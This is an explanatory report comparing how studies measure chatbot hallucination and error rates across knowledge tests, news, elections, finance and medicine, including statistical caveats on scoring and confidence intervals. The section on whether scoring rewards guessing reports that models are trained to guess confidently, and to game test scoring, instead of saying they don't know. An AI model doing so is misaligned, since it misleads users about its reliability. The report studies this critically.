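The hallucination rate can also be misleading. Jackson and colleagues put Claude 4.5 Haiku in a group with "higher reliability" because its hallucination rate was only 26%. But its accuracy was 16%, so it gave about 14 wrong answers for every 10 right ones, compared with about 13 for GPT-5. Haiku declined to answer much more often, which is useful if a program can then look up the answer. But a user who received an answer from Haiku had no more reason to trust it than one from GPT-5.

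Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience in October 2026, with 3,000 questions. According to its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than before. This makes it hard to compare the latest rates with older ones. In September, for example, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra, whose rate in November was 59%. The apparent increase from 51% may come partly or wholly from the new questions.

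The table gives the company's figures from October to December 2026. "Effort" is a setting for how much computation a model uses before it answers. The rate for Claude Fable 5.2 is calculated from its accuracy of 79% and its net score (formerly called the index) of 67. Those figures imply about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, out of the 21 it did not get right.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
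|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Maximum | About 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest accuracy on the test, but they give wrong answers to more than half of the questions they don't get right. Gemini 4 Argon gives wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it doesn't get right, so it is wrong on at most 4% of all questions. Its net score is still lower than Fable's, so it must have answered fewer questions correctly. Which model is the better choice depends on whether the user can easily check an answer or look it up elsewhere.

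If a model's hallucination rate is the number of questions it gets wrong divided by the number it gets wrong or declines, the rate can rise even though the model makes no more errors. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 20. Its rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%. If its developers teach it the answers to 15 of the questions it used to decline, it will get 75 right and still get 20 wrong, but decline only 5. Its rate will then be 20 out of 25, or 80%.

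A model that gets few questions right can also have a very low rate. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the company's list in June 2026, at 1%. When it did not give the right answer, it almost always declined or gave a partial one. A model that gets 3 questions right and 1 wrong, and declines the other 96, also has a rate of about 1%.

Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its overall ranking of models, where accuracy has a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 100%, has a weight of 5%. Chatbots A and B would each get 6.5 out of a possible 15 points under this formula. A chatbot that declined every question would get 5, while GPT-5 would have scored 4.85 with its 2025 results. It is hard to defend a formula that puts a chatbot that answers nothing ahead of one that answers 39% of difficult questions correctly, although this is unlikely to happen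 in the overall ranking because it also includes eight other tests.

### Does scoring reward guessing?

Kalai and colleagues, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that models guess because developers train and test them in ways that reward guessing. They expect a model to make some errors after the first stage of training, in which it learns from a large collection of text. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern, so it has little evidence to use if the date appears in the text only once. They argue mathematically that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

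Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but of ten popular tests that the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for that answer and one gave partial credit. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a model that is 10% sure of an answer can expect 0.1 points from guessing and none from abstaining. Guessing never lowers the score under this rule, so a developer who wants a high score should prefer a model that always guesses. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

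Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and tell the model the penalty in advance. The instructions would set a confidence threshold *t*, and a wrong answer would cost *t* / (1 − *t*) points. A right answer would still earn 1 and "I don't know" would earn 0. A model whose chance of being right is *x* can then expect

*x* − (1 − *x*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is above zero only if *x* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% requires a penalty of 9. For 75% the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2.

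The choice of penalty can reverse a ranking, as the scores for chatbots A and B show:

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| 50% | 1 | 24 | 10 |
| 75% | 3 | −48 | −50 |
| 90% | 9 | −264 | −230 |

Applying the higher penalties to answers the chatbots have already given would be unfair, since both might have declined more questions if they had known about them. This is why the researchers want the threshold in the instructions. AA-Omniscience falls somewhat short of this. Its index uses a penalty of 1, so a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. But a model told to answer only if "confident" might reasonably decline at 60%, and would then score lower on average than if it had answered.

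The argument about test scores is sound, but it doesn't establish how much of the guessing in today's chatbots comes from scoring. The paper contains a proof and a survey of tests, but no experiment showing that models guess less when developers change the scoring. The fall from 92% to 51% between two OpenAI models shows that a developer can reduce guessing without giving up accuracy, but it doesn't show that new scoring caused the reduction.

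A sceptic could also reply that penalties don't remove the incentive to game the test, because they can reward refusing to answer when a user may prefer a clearly labelled guess. On the original AA-Omniscience index, a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

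Kalai and colleagues accept that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are too few categories. A chatbot can also hedge, ask what the user means, or reply "sometime in autumn" when it isn't sure of the day. They say the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error could do, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem and the user. A stated threshold is a workable compromise, since even an arbitrary one allows a fair comparison if every model's instructions include it.

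They also argue that adding more hallucination tests won't be enough while the best-known tests still reward guessing. The Artificial Analysis ranking partly supports this. It now gives some weight to hallucination, but twice as much to HLE-Diamond, a test of difficult academic questions that counts only correct answers.

### The Hong Kong ranking

In *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong tested 37 Chinese and American models in a Chinese-language setting and combined two kinds of error in one score. The "factual" score covers conflicts with the real world, whether the model gets a known fact wrong or invents an event. The "faithful" score covers departures from the instructions or the supplied text, including missed requirements, unrequested additions and formatting errors.

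HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* lists both scores and a final score for each model, where higher is better. The final scores match a plain average of the other two, apart from small rounding differences.

| Model | Factual | Faithful | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Thinking) | 72 | 100 | 86 |
| Claude 4 Opus (Thinking) | 73 | 92 | 83 |
| Grok 4 | 71 | 80 | 76 |
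| o3 | 49 | 100 | 75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52 | 68 | 60 |
| Grok 3 | 36 | 84 | 60 |

DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 tie at 60, but most users should prefer one to the other, because DeepSeek-R1 did much better on facts and Grok 3 was better at following instructions and sticking to a text. Grok 4 and o3 are one point apart, although their factual scores differ by 22 points. If the factual score had counted for two-thirds of the total, Grok 4 would have led o3 by 74 to 66. Claude 4 Opus (Thinking) would have come first on facts alone.

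Even the separate scores mix different kinds of error. The factual score counts wrong dates and invented events together, so it can't show which models fabricate most. The faithful score counts a formatting slip the same way as a contradiction of the user's document, though the contradiction could have much worse consequences.

Every model had a higher faithful score than factual score. HKU Business School concludes that models tend to follow instructions strictly but fabricate facts. However, the factual questions may have been harder. Two scores out of 100 are not necessarily on the same scale, which is also a reason to be wary of averaging them.

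### Confidence intervals for rare errors

An error rate from a sample of answers is only an estimate, and a confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved it. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The usual formula, for an observed rate *r* in *n* answers, is

*r* ± 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*) / *n*).

This works well for common errors in large samples. Vectara, a company that ranks models by how often their summaries contain hallucinations, enlarged its test from 1,000 articles to more than 7,700 to reduce the influence of chance. For a model with a 5% error rate, that narrows the margin of error from about 1.4 percentage points either way to about 0.5.

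The formula breaks down for rare errors. If an evaluator finds 3 fabrications in 300 answers, the observed rate is 1% and the interval runs from −0.1% to 2.1%, but a rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval avoids this:

[*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96. It gives a range of about 0.3% to 2.9%, so the highest plausible rate is more than eight times the lowest.

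Finding no errors in a sample doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* answers is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on *r* of roughly 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. An evaluator who finds no fabrications in 300 answers can therefore rule out rates above about 1%, but not a rate of one in 200.

Perfect scores in the Hong Kong ranking need the same caution. All the faithful scores are multiples of four, which would fit a test with only 25 equally weighted items. If the test did have 25 such items, a model that scored 100 could still have a true failure rate of about 11%.

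Small samples also make it difficult to compare chatbots. Suppose two chatbots each give 300 answers, and one produces 3 fabrications and the other 9. Even if both were equally prone to fabrication, chance would divide the 12 fabrications at least this unevenly about 15% of the time. *FaithBench* bases its percentages on 61 summaries per model. GPT-4o's 39% is 24 summaries, with an interval from 28% to 52%, and second-placed GPT-3.5 Turbo had only three more unwanted hallucinations. Because every model summarized the same passages, a passage-by-passage comparison could distinguish the models somewhat better than the intervals suggest.

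The margin of error in an error rate depends on its denominator, which may be much smaller than the number of questions. AA-Omniscience v1.1 has 3,000 questions, but the denominator for Claude Fable 5.2's hallucination rate is only the 630 or so it didn't get right. Its rate of 57% therefore has a margin of about 4 points either way, before allowing for rounding, so the difference between it and GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% may be chance. As models get more questions right, the denominator shrinks and the rate becomes less certain.

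Claims from the same answer provide less information than the same number of independent claims, because their errors cluster. If each answer contains *m* claims and the correlation between errors in the same answer is ρ, a common approximation is to divide the number of claims by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

With ten claims per answer and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the divisor is 2.8, so 3,000 claims carry about as much information as 1,070 independent ones. An evaluator who ignores this correlation will publish a confidence interval that is too narrow. The same problem arises when many prompts are about one rumour, as in NewsGuard's audits.

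These intervals account for random variation in the sample but not for mistakes in the labels, which can be a bigger problem when errors are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers contain a fabrication, and a judge model catches 9 of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 990. It will flag about 29 answers, about 20 of them wrongly, so the published rate will be 2.9% instead of 1%. A larger sample will narrow the interval but won't correct the rate.

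If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates from a sample that people have checked, a simple correction is

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

Here it gives (0.029 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02), or about 1%. But the result is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If the evaluator assumed a rate of 1% instead of 2%, the corrected figure would be more than twice as high. For a rare category, it is usually safer to have a person check every answer the judge flags, which in this example means reading 29 answers instead of 1,000. The evaluator can then check a separate sample of unflagged answers to estimate how many fabrications the judge missed.

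## Error types compared in news, elections and money

In the study that led to the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, 22 public broadcasters published a rate for each kind of chatbot error as well as a total. One chatbot had a far higher total than the other three, but its rate of factual errors was no higher.

The broadcasters came from 18 countries and worked in 14 languages. They put 30 core questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions, such as "Is Trump starting a trade war?", were based on audiences' searches. Each prompt asked the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own journalism where possible. According to the EBU, 271 journalists judged the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. The main results cover 2,709 answers to the core questions.

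The journalists called a factual error "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader, and recorded smaller ones as "some issues". For sourcing, they also counted a missing link to a specific page as a significant issue, so even a completely accurate answer could have one.

By these definitions, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. Significant sourcing problems affected 31% of answers, accuracy problems 20% and missing context 14%.

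### One total, four chatbots

The table shows the percentage of each chatbot's answers with a significant issue. The rates for individual criteria come from the counts at the end of the broadcasters' report, and the rate for quotes covers only answers that contained a quote.

| Significant issue | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |
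| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| General accuracy | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Direct quotes | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% |
| Context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

Gemini had the fewest significant problems with general accuracy, 94 in 675 answers, and ChatGPT had the most, 135 in 678, although the top row alone makes Gemini look about twice as unreliable as the others. Gemini did worse on quotations, and when the broadcasters combined general accuracy with quotes, all four chatbots fell between 18% and 22%.

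Gemini's high total came mainly from sourcing. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made a claim about its sources that was wrong or impossible to check, such as "according to Radio France" with a link to a different outlet. No other chatbot made such claims in more than 4% of answers. The broadcasters suggest that Gemini may have responded to their request to use particular sources by naming the broadcaster without using its work. If so, people who don't request particular sources would see this problem less often.

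Gemini also raised the overall rate of significant issues. It wrote a quarter of the answers but about 42% of those with a significant issue. About 34% of the other three chatbots' answers had such an issue.

Copilot's weakness was context. The Swedish broadcaster SVT attributed this to Copilot's short answers, which leave little room to explain a complicated story. A user who wants a quick fact might prefer Copilot, but one who wants to understand a dispute probably would not. The totals, 37% for Copilot and 36% for ChatGPT, don't show this difference.

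The EBU press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) says that assistants do this "45% of the time". That overstates the results, because an accurate answer without a link is hard to check but doesn't misrepresent anything. A more suitable figure, from the full report, is that 15% of answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content had significant inaccuracies or misquotations in what they took from it. Counting opinions that chatbots wrongly attributed to broadcasters would raise that figure, though it is unclear by how much.

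The overall rate of significant issues also depended on which questions the test included. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, as did 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, but only 9% of answers about how many countries were hosting the 2026 World Cup.

The share of answers with a significant issue also varied by broadcaster, from 26% to 67%. Each broadcaster judged only about 120 core answers, and some journalists may have been stricter than others despite shared instructions and examples. The study's designers warn against using these differences to rank countries or languages. Project teams rechecked every significant issue the journalists reported, which would have removed false alarms but not found errors the journalists missed.

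### Did the chatbots improve?

The BBC had tested the same four chatbots in December 2024. Between that test and its later test, the share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237. Problems with context fell from 22% to 13%, and opinions presented as facts fell from 12% to 3%. Accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%.

The 14-point fall in the total is unlikely to be due to chance. The six-point fall in accuracy problems is less certain, because the margin of error for samples of this size is about seven points either way. Much of that fall came from Gemini, which dropped from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy.

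Changes in the test could have pushed the results in either direction. The first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and the second used free ones, which might have hidden some improvement. But the broadcasters had to choose their questions further in advance for the second round, so it probably included fewer breaking stories, which are difficult for chatbots. Some definitions also changed slightly, and only the BBC took part in both rounds.

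Developers have since replaced the models. During the study, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI had already made GPT-5 the free default by the time the study came out in October 2025. The rates describe mid-2025 services and are a poor guide to how often today's chatbots get the news wrong.

### Questions about a fixed set of documents

A chatbot that searches the web can fail because it finds a bad page. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) removed that possibility by giving the documents directly to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM. The collection had 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States. They asked five questions, from a broad request for the main arguments to a detailed one about particular court cases, and repeated them with 10, 100 and all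 300 documents. ChatGPT accepted no more than 100 documents, so it gave 10 answers, while the other two tools gave 15 each.

A hallucination in this study was a plausible statement that the documents did not support, whether or not it was true. Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one hallucination, including 40% of the answers from both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% of those from NotebookLM.

Few of the errors were invented people or wrong numbers, although there were several fabricated quotations. The researchers sorted errors with the scheme by Rawte and colleagues, and nearly all of them ended up under "miscellaneous". Hagar and colleagues then found two main patterns in that category:

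- **Unsupported descriptions of a source.** A tool would say that an article was "written for a general audience", for example, when nothing in the documents said so.
- **Lost attribution.** A senator's opinion at a hearing became a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok.

The second pattern seems much more serious. A legal filing probably is meant for lawyers, so a reporter who repeated that description would seldom mislead anyone, but printing the senator's opinion as fact would be a real mistake. Copilot made the same mistake in the broadcasters' study when it took a Czech politician's praise of NATO's security guarantees from an interview and presented it as fact. Both patterns count equally towards the 40%, but the severity ratings separate the errors to some extent. The researchers rated half of the hallucinations moderate and 14% alarming. In one alarming case, ChatGPT described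 the proposed ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, which the cited document did not say.

Hagar and colleagues conclude that a newsroom's choice of tool matters more than how it words its prompts, because NotebookLM hallucinated at a third of the others' rate. The sample is too small to be confident of this. If the tools were equally prone to hallucinate, chance would still split the 12 faulty answers at least this unevenly between NotebookLM and the other two about 15% of the time. Only one researcher labelled the answers. Hagar and colleagues describe their findings as directional and do not claim precise error rates.

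The paper's results section lists 10 answers for Gemini and 15 for ChatGPT, the reverse of its methods section. The percentages are the same either way. The methods section is probably right, because its numbers imply 36 hallucinations in total, and the researchers reported the five they rated alarming as 14% of the total.

Gemini's 40% here covers unsupported statements of any severity, including true ones, while its 14% for general accuracy in the broadcasters' study covers only factual errors that could materially mislead a reader. The difference between the two figures is therefore not evidence that Gemini does worse with documents than with the web.

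### The same question every day

Asking a chatbot each question only once can't show whether its answers change from day to day. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, describes a test in which fact checkers asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. For the first report, they labelled the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

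Full Fact scored the answers on five criteria:

- **Factuality:** the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- **Transparency:** the chatbot cites good sources, admits uncertainty and separates fact from opinion.
- **Timeliness:** the information is current, and the chatbot recognizes when its knowledge may be out of date.
- **Consistency:** the answer stays materially the same from day to day and when the wording of the question changes.
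- **Civic responsibility:** answers on democratic questions are balanced and don't amplify misinformation.

Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive civic questions. But chatbots repeatedly presented old information as current, and rules for one part of the United Kingdom as applying everywhere. At the elections of May 2026, people needed photo ID to vote for an English council but not for the Scottish or Welsh parliament, so the answer "You need photo ID to vote" would have been true only for some users. An evaluator could call it a factual inaccuracy or an omission, depending on whether the question said where the user lived.

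The five criteria overlap, so adding up failures across them would count some errors twice. An outdated benefit rate, for example, fails on both timeliness and factuality. Consistency is different because it applies to a set of answers. If a chatbot gives the wrong figure on Sunday and the right one on Monday, a rater can label each answer for factuality separately but has to compare the two to find the inconsistency.

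### What voters need to know

US election rules are also a good test of chatbots because they differ from place to place and change between elections. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) collected 2,400 answers from six models in June 2026 for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. They asked 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and Spanish. Fifteen covered ordinary matters such as registration and postal voting, and five were leading questions that brought up disputed or false claims.

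The researchers first wrote a full answer to each ordinary question from official sources. Analysts then gave each response one of these labels:

- **Accurate, specific and clear.**
- **Incomplete:** the main answer is right, but a voter who followed it could have a ballot rejected, miss a deadline or be turned away.
- **Outdated:** the response presents old dates or rules as current.
- **Inaccurate:** the response contradicts the reference answer or invents something, such as a deadline or required document.

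In English, 29% of the responses to ordinary questions were incomplete (16%), outdated (about 6%) or inaccurate (about 6%). The report's summary says that the outdated and inaccurate responses, 12% together, could meaningfully mislead voters and affect their ability to vote. But by the report's own definition, an incomplete answer could also cause someone to lose their vote. A reader concerned about lost votes therefore has good reason to use 29%, although de la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge that some of the missing details would merely have been useful.

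The kind of error suggests possible remedies. Arizona voters have five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix a signature that officials can't verify, but every model except Gemini gave the old deadline of five business days. When nearly every model makes the same mistake, the current rule is probably hard to find online, and better official pages might help. In Ohio, by contrast, the best model answered 83% of questions accurately and completely and the worst answered 30%, which suggests differences between the models.

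The models left out more information when researchers asked about it less directly. Utah asks postal voters for four digits from an identification number, but officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When the question was about this rule, 10 of 12 responses mentioned the signature check. For three other questions about postal voting, only 9 of 36 responses mentioned the four digits, and 4 of those 9 mentioned the signature check. The models could evidently find the information, but voters usually had to know to ask for it.

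Citations were not a reliable sign of accuracy. GPT-5.5 gave 867 citations, 95% of them to government sites, and answered 89% of the English questions accurately and completely. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave 2,648, only 38% of them to government sites, and scored 84%. Responses with no citations did much worse, and only about a third were complete. These results and Gemini's in the broadcasters' study are a strong reason to measure sourcing and accuracy separately.

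The share of accurate and complete answers was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish. Nearly two-thirds of the difference came from incomplete or unclear answers. An evaluator who counted only false or outdated statements would have found a much smaller gap, with 12% in English and 18% in Spanish.

Misinformation was rare by comparison. The models refuted the claim in 91% of English responses to leading questions and endorsed it in 1%. This is better than chatbots have done in NewsGuard's audits, but many of the claims in these questions concerned old controversies that journalists had already investigated thoroughly. Five of the six models failed to refute a less specific claim about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that new or local rumours could produce worse results.

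The ten states are also atypical because the researchers chose them partly for recent legal changes and past controversies. They asked each question only once. They reached five of the models through developer interfaces, which may lack the safeguards of the public apps, and collected Meta's answers by hand.

### Three election studies

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good also tested chatbots before the November 2026 midterm elections, using the consultancy Dewey Square Group. Its *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) covers 151,872 answers from seven chatbots and search tools about 63 races. The best-known figure applies only to answers about voting logistics collected in October, not to all 151,872.

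In a third study, the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. For elections, it counted an answer as a failure if the answer fell short on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

The table shows how much the rates depend on what each study counted. The figures for the nonprofit come from NPR's reporting, as Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes it.

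| Study | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Forum AI | Failure on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |
| Forum AI | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 29% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| Innovating for the Public Good | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
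| Innovating for the Public Good | An error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |

Forum AI's total shows even more clearly than the broadcasters' 45% that an overall failure rate can be much higher than the rate of factual errors. By Forum AI's count, chatbots failed on 90% of election questions, but nearly two-thirds of the answers contained no factual error.

The 12% and the 13.9% are the most comparable figures in the table, since both count outdated and inaccurate answers about how to vote. Their closeness is mildly reassuring, though the two studies tested different tools with different questions in different months. The 5.9% is not comparable with the 12%, although both studies describe these as answers that could mislead voters. De la Fuente and colleagues' 12% includes every outdated or inaccurate answer, while the nonprofit's 5.9% includes only errors that could have consequences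 such as a voter missing a deadline.

Similar error rates for a single chatbot can also cover different kinds of errors. In the nonprofit's test, Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In the other study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell short on 36% of the English questions, but that figure includes incomplete answers, so it doesn't confirm that a third of Claude's answers were wrong.

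McQue (2026) reported the companies' responses for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. That is a fair objection to any test meant to represent ordinary users, and it would also apply to most of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's results. The nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results on Claude's website, which suggests that missing safeguards were not the main cause. Microsoft said that it had improved Copilot's election answers. Confirming or refuting that would require repeating the test that produced the October results.

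### Money questions

In September 2026 the British financial technology firm Saturn published a test of 18 models on 121 financial questions. The models failed 57% of the time on average, and 88% on complex questions. Chen (2026) writes in *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time* that these failures included both incorrect and incomplete answers.

Most headlines left out the word "incomplete". Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) and Randall's *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (2026) both present the whole 57% as inaccurate or wrong answers. This could greatly overstate the number of wrong answers. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study, more than half of the flawed English answers were incomplete but had the main point right. The proportion may well be different for money questions, and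 the 57% figure doesn't show how many answers were only incomplete.

金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese account of the Financial Times' coverage, describes several errors. Some models overlooked tax changes about to take effect. One invented a rule that people who move abroad can stop repaying their student loans. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained a pension rule wrongly, and a user who relied on its answer could have faced a £17,500 tax charge. An evaluator might label these an omission, a fabrication and a factual inaccuracy.

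The failure rate on complex questions is high partly because they involve calculations with several steps, according to 金融界, and one mistake usually makes the result wrong. By the formula for answers with several claims, a 30% chance of error at each of six steps would make 88% of the calculations wrong. The models could therefore fail 88% of the questions without misunderstanding 88% of the rules involved.

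Saturn ran the test more than 10,000 times by asking up to 18 models the same 121 questions up to five times each. The best model, Claude Opus 5 in its reasoning mode, failed 39% of the time. If its five answers to a question usually succeeded or failed together, the margin of error on that figure would be about nine percentage points either way, as if it had answered each question only once.

The election figure most comparable to Saturn's 57% is the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's 29%, because both include incomplete answers. The gap doesn't show that chatbots know less about money than about voting, because Saturn's questions included long calculations, its 18 models included weaker ones, and the two teams may have defined a complete answer differently. Saturn's comparisons among its own models are more dependable, because every model was tested on the same questions and judged by the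 same standard. Newer models generally did better than older ones, and paid models did better than free ones.

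## Error types compared in medicine, law, scholarship and everyday use

People who test chatbots on medical questions, like those who test financial advice, must decide whether to count an incomplete answer as wrong. Two teams that published in May 2026 decided differently. One reported inaccuracies in 19% of answers, and the other reported "minor confabulations" in 93.3%.

### Minor errors in medical answers

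The lower figure comes from Liu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of the quality, reliability, and readability*. In November 2025 they asked each of five models 20 questions about gestational hypertension, which is high blood pressure that develops during pregnancy. An obstetrician scored the accuracy of all 100 answers from 1 to 5. A score of 5 meant no factual errors, 4 meant "only minor omissions or imprecision", and 3 meant factual inaccuracies without direct clinical harm. Liu and colleagues counted scores of 3 or lower as inaccurate and 2 or lower as potentially harmful, but no answer scored below 3.

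| Model | Completely accurate | Minor omissions or imprecision | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| Doubao | 4 | 15 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 18 | 0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Wenxin Yiyan | 0 | 2 | 18 |

Wenxin Yiyan, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, gave 18 of the 19 inaccurate answers. The other four chatbots together gave one inaccurate answer in 80, so the overall rate of 19% is a poor guide to their accuracy. Gemini gave no inaccurate answers and no completely accurate ones, so its error rate is either 0% or 100%, depending on whether minor flaws count as errors. Only one specialist scored accuracy, and a slightly more lenient or stricter one could have scored many answers differently.

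*Identification of quality and safety concerns in AI chatbot responses* (Babun and Oluş, 2026) covers 90 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot gave in January 2025 to 30 questions patients have about sedation. Two reviewers checked the answers for confabulations, defined as statements that were inaccurate, lacked clinical support or could mislead. The mildest grade covered any "minor overgeneralization or incomplete statement". Of the 90 answers, 84 received that grade, two contained a moderate confabulation, none contained a major one, and four had no confabulation.

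A broadly accurate sentence therefore qualified as a confabulation if it left something out. Babun and Oluş acknowledge that this probably helped to produce the high figure. Liu and colleagues had a similar category, a score of 4, and treated those answers as accurate. Applying both thresholds to both sets of answers changes the comparison:

| What counts as an error | Gestational hypertension | Sedation |
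|---|---|---|
| Any flaw, however minor | 77% | 96% |
| Anything worse than minor | 19% | 2% |

The sedation answers are somewhat worse under the stricter rule and much better under the more lenient one. The table can't establish which subject is harder, because the two scales don't match exactly and the models were ten months apart. But it does show that most of the gap between 19% and 93% comes from the cutoff each team chose.

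*Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, a study of wrist injuries, found a clinically inaccurate or misleading statement in eight of 44 answers (18.2%), close to the earlier 19%. None gave potentially harmful advice. The errors were again unevenly distributed, with four each from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash and none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. But each chatbot gave only 11 answers, so the true error rate of a chatbot that made no errors could still be as high as 24%.

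### "Highly problematic" answers

*How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reported in the Irish Times in June that a fifth of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic". The figure and the five chatbots match those in the BMJ Open audit that BMJ Group publicized in April. The researchers had questioned the chatbots in February 2025, so the answers were 16 months old when the newspaper covered them.

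CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that, of 250 answers, 19.6% were highly problematic and another 30% somewhat problematic. An answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead an ordinary user who followed it without professional guidance to an ineffective treatment or to harm. The raters also looked for false balance between scientific and unscientific claims. An answer could therefore be problematic even if every sentence in it was true, for example if it gave equal space to a proven cancer treatment and an unproven one.

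The researchers chose questions on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance because misinformation is common in those areas. They worded the questions to push chatbots towards bad advice, and acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. Open-ended questions, which usually asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. A list gives a chatbot more chances to include something bad. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance, perhaps because official guidance on vaccines and cancer is easier to find.

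The audit's 19.6% is hard to compare with the 19% for gestational hypertension because the two figures measure different things. Liu and colleagues' specialist judged that none of the 19 inaccurate answers could cause direct harm.

Some researchers include harm in the definition of hallucination. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* proposes seven categories of medical hallucination, including false medical facts, fabricated references, ignored instructions, and "harmful or unsafe recommendations". The last category will overlap with the others, because a false fact about a dose can also be an unsafe recommendation.

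### Counting omissions separately

A reviewer can find a false statement by reading the answer, but needs a list of what the answer should have contained to find an omission. The choice of items on that list can determine how many omissions the reviewer counts.

Babun and Oluş checked every answer against the same ten safety points, including fasting, having an escort, and not driving afterwards. The average answer omitted 75% of them. But an answer about anxiety lost a point for not mentioning driving, which few patients would expect it to cover. Ten anaesthesiologists rated Gemini's answers an average of 4.73 out of 5 for appropriateness, although those answers omitted 69% of the points. The specialists evidently expected less of a single answer than the checklist required.

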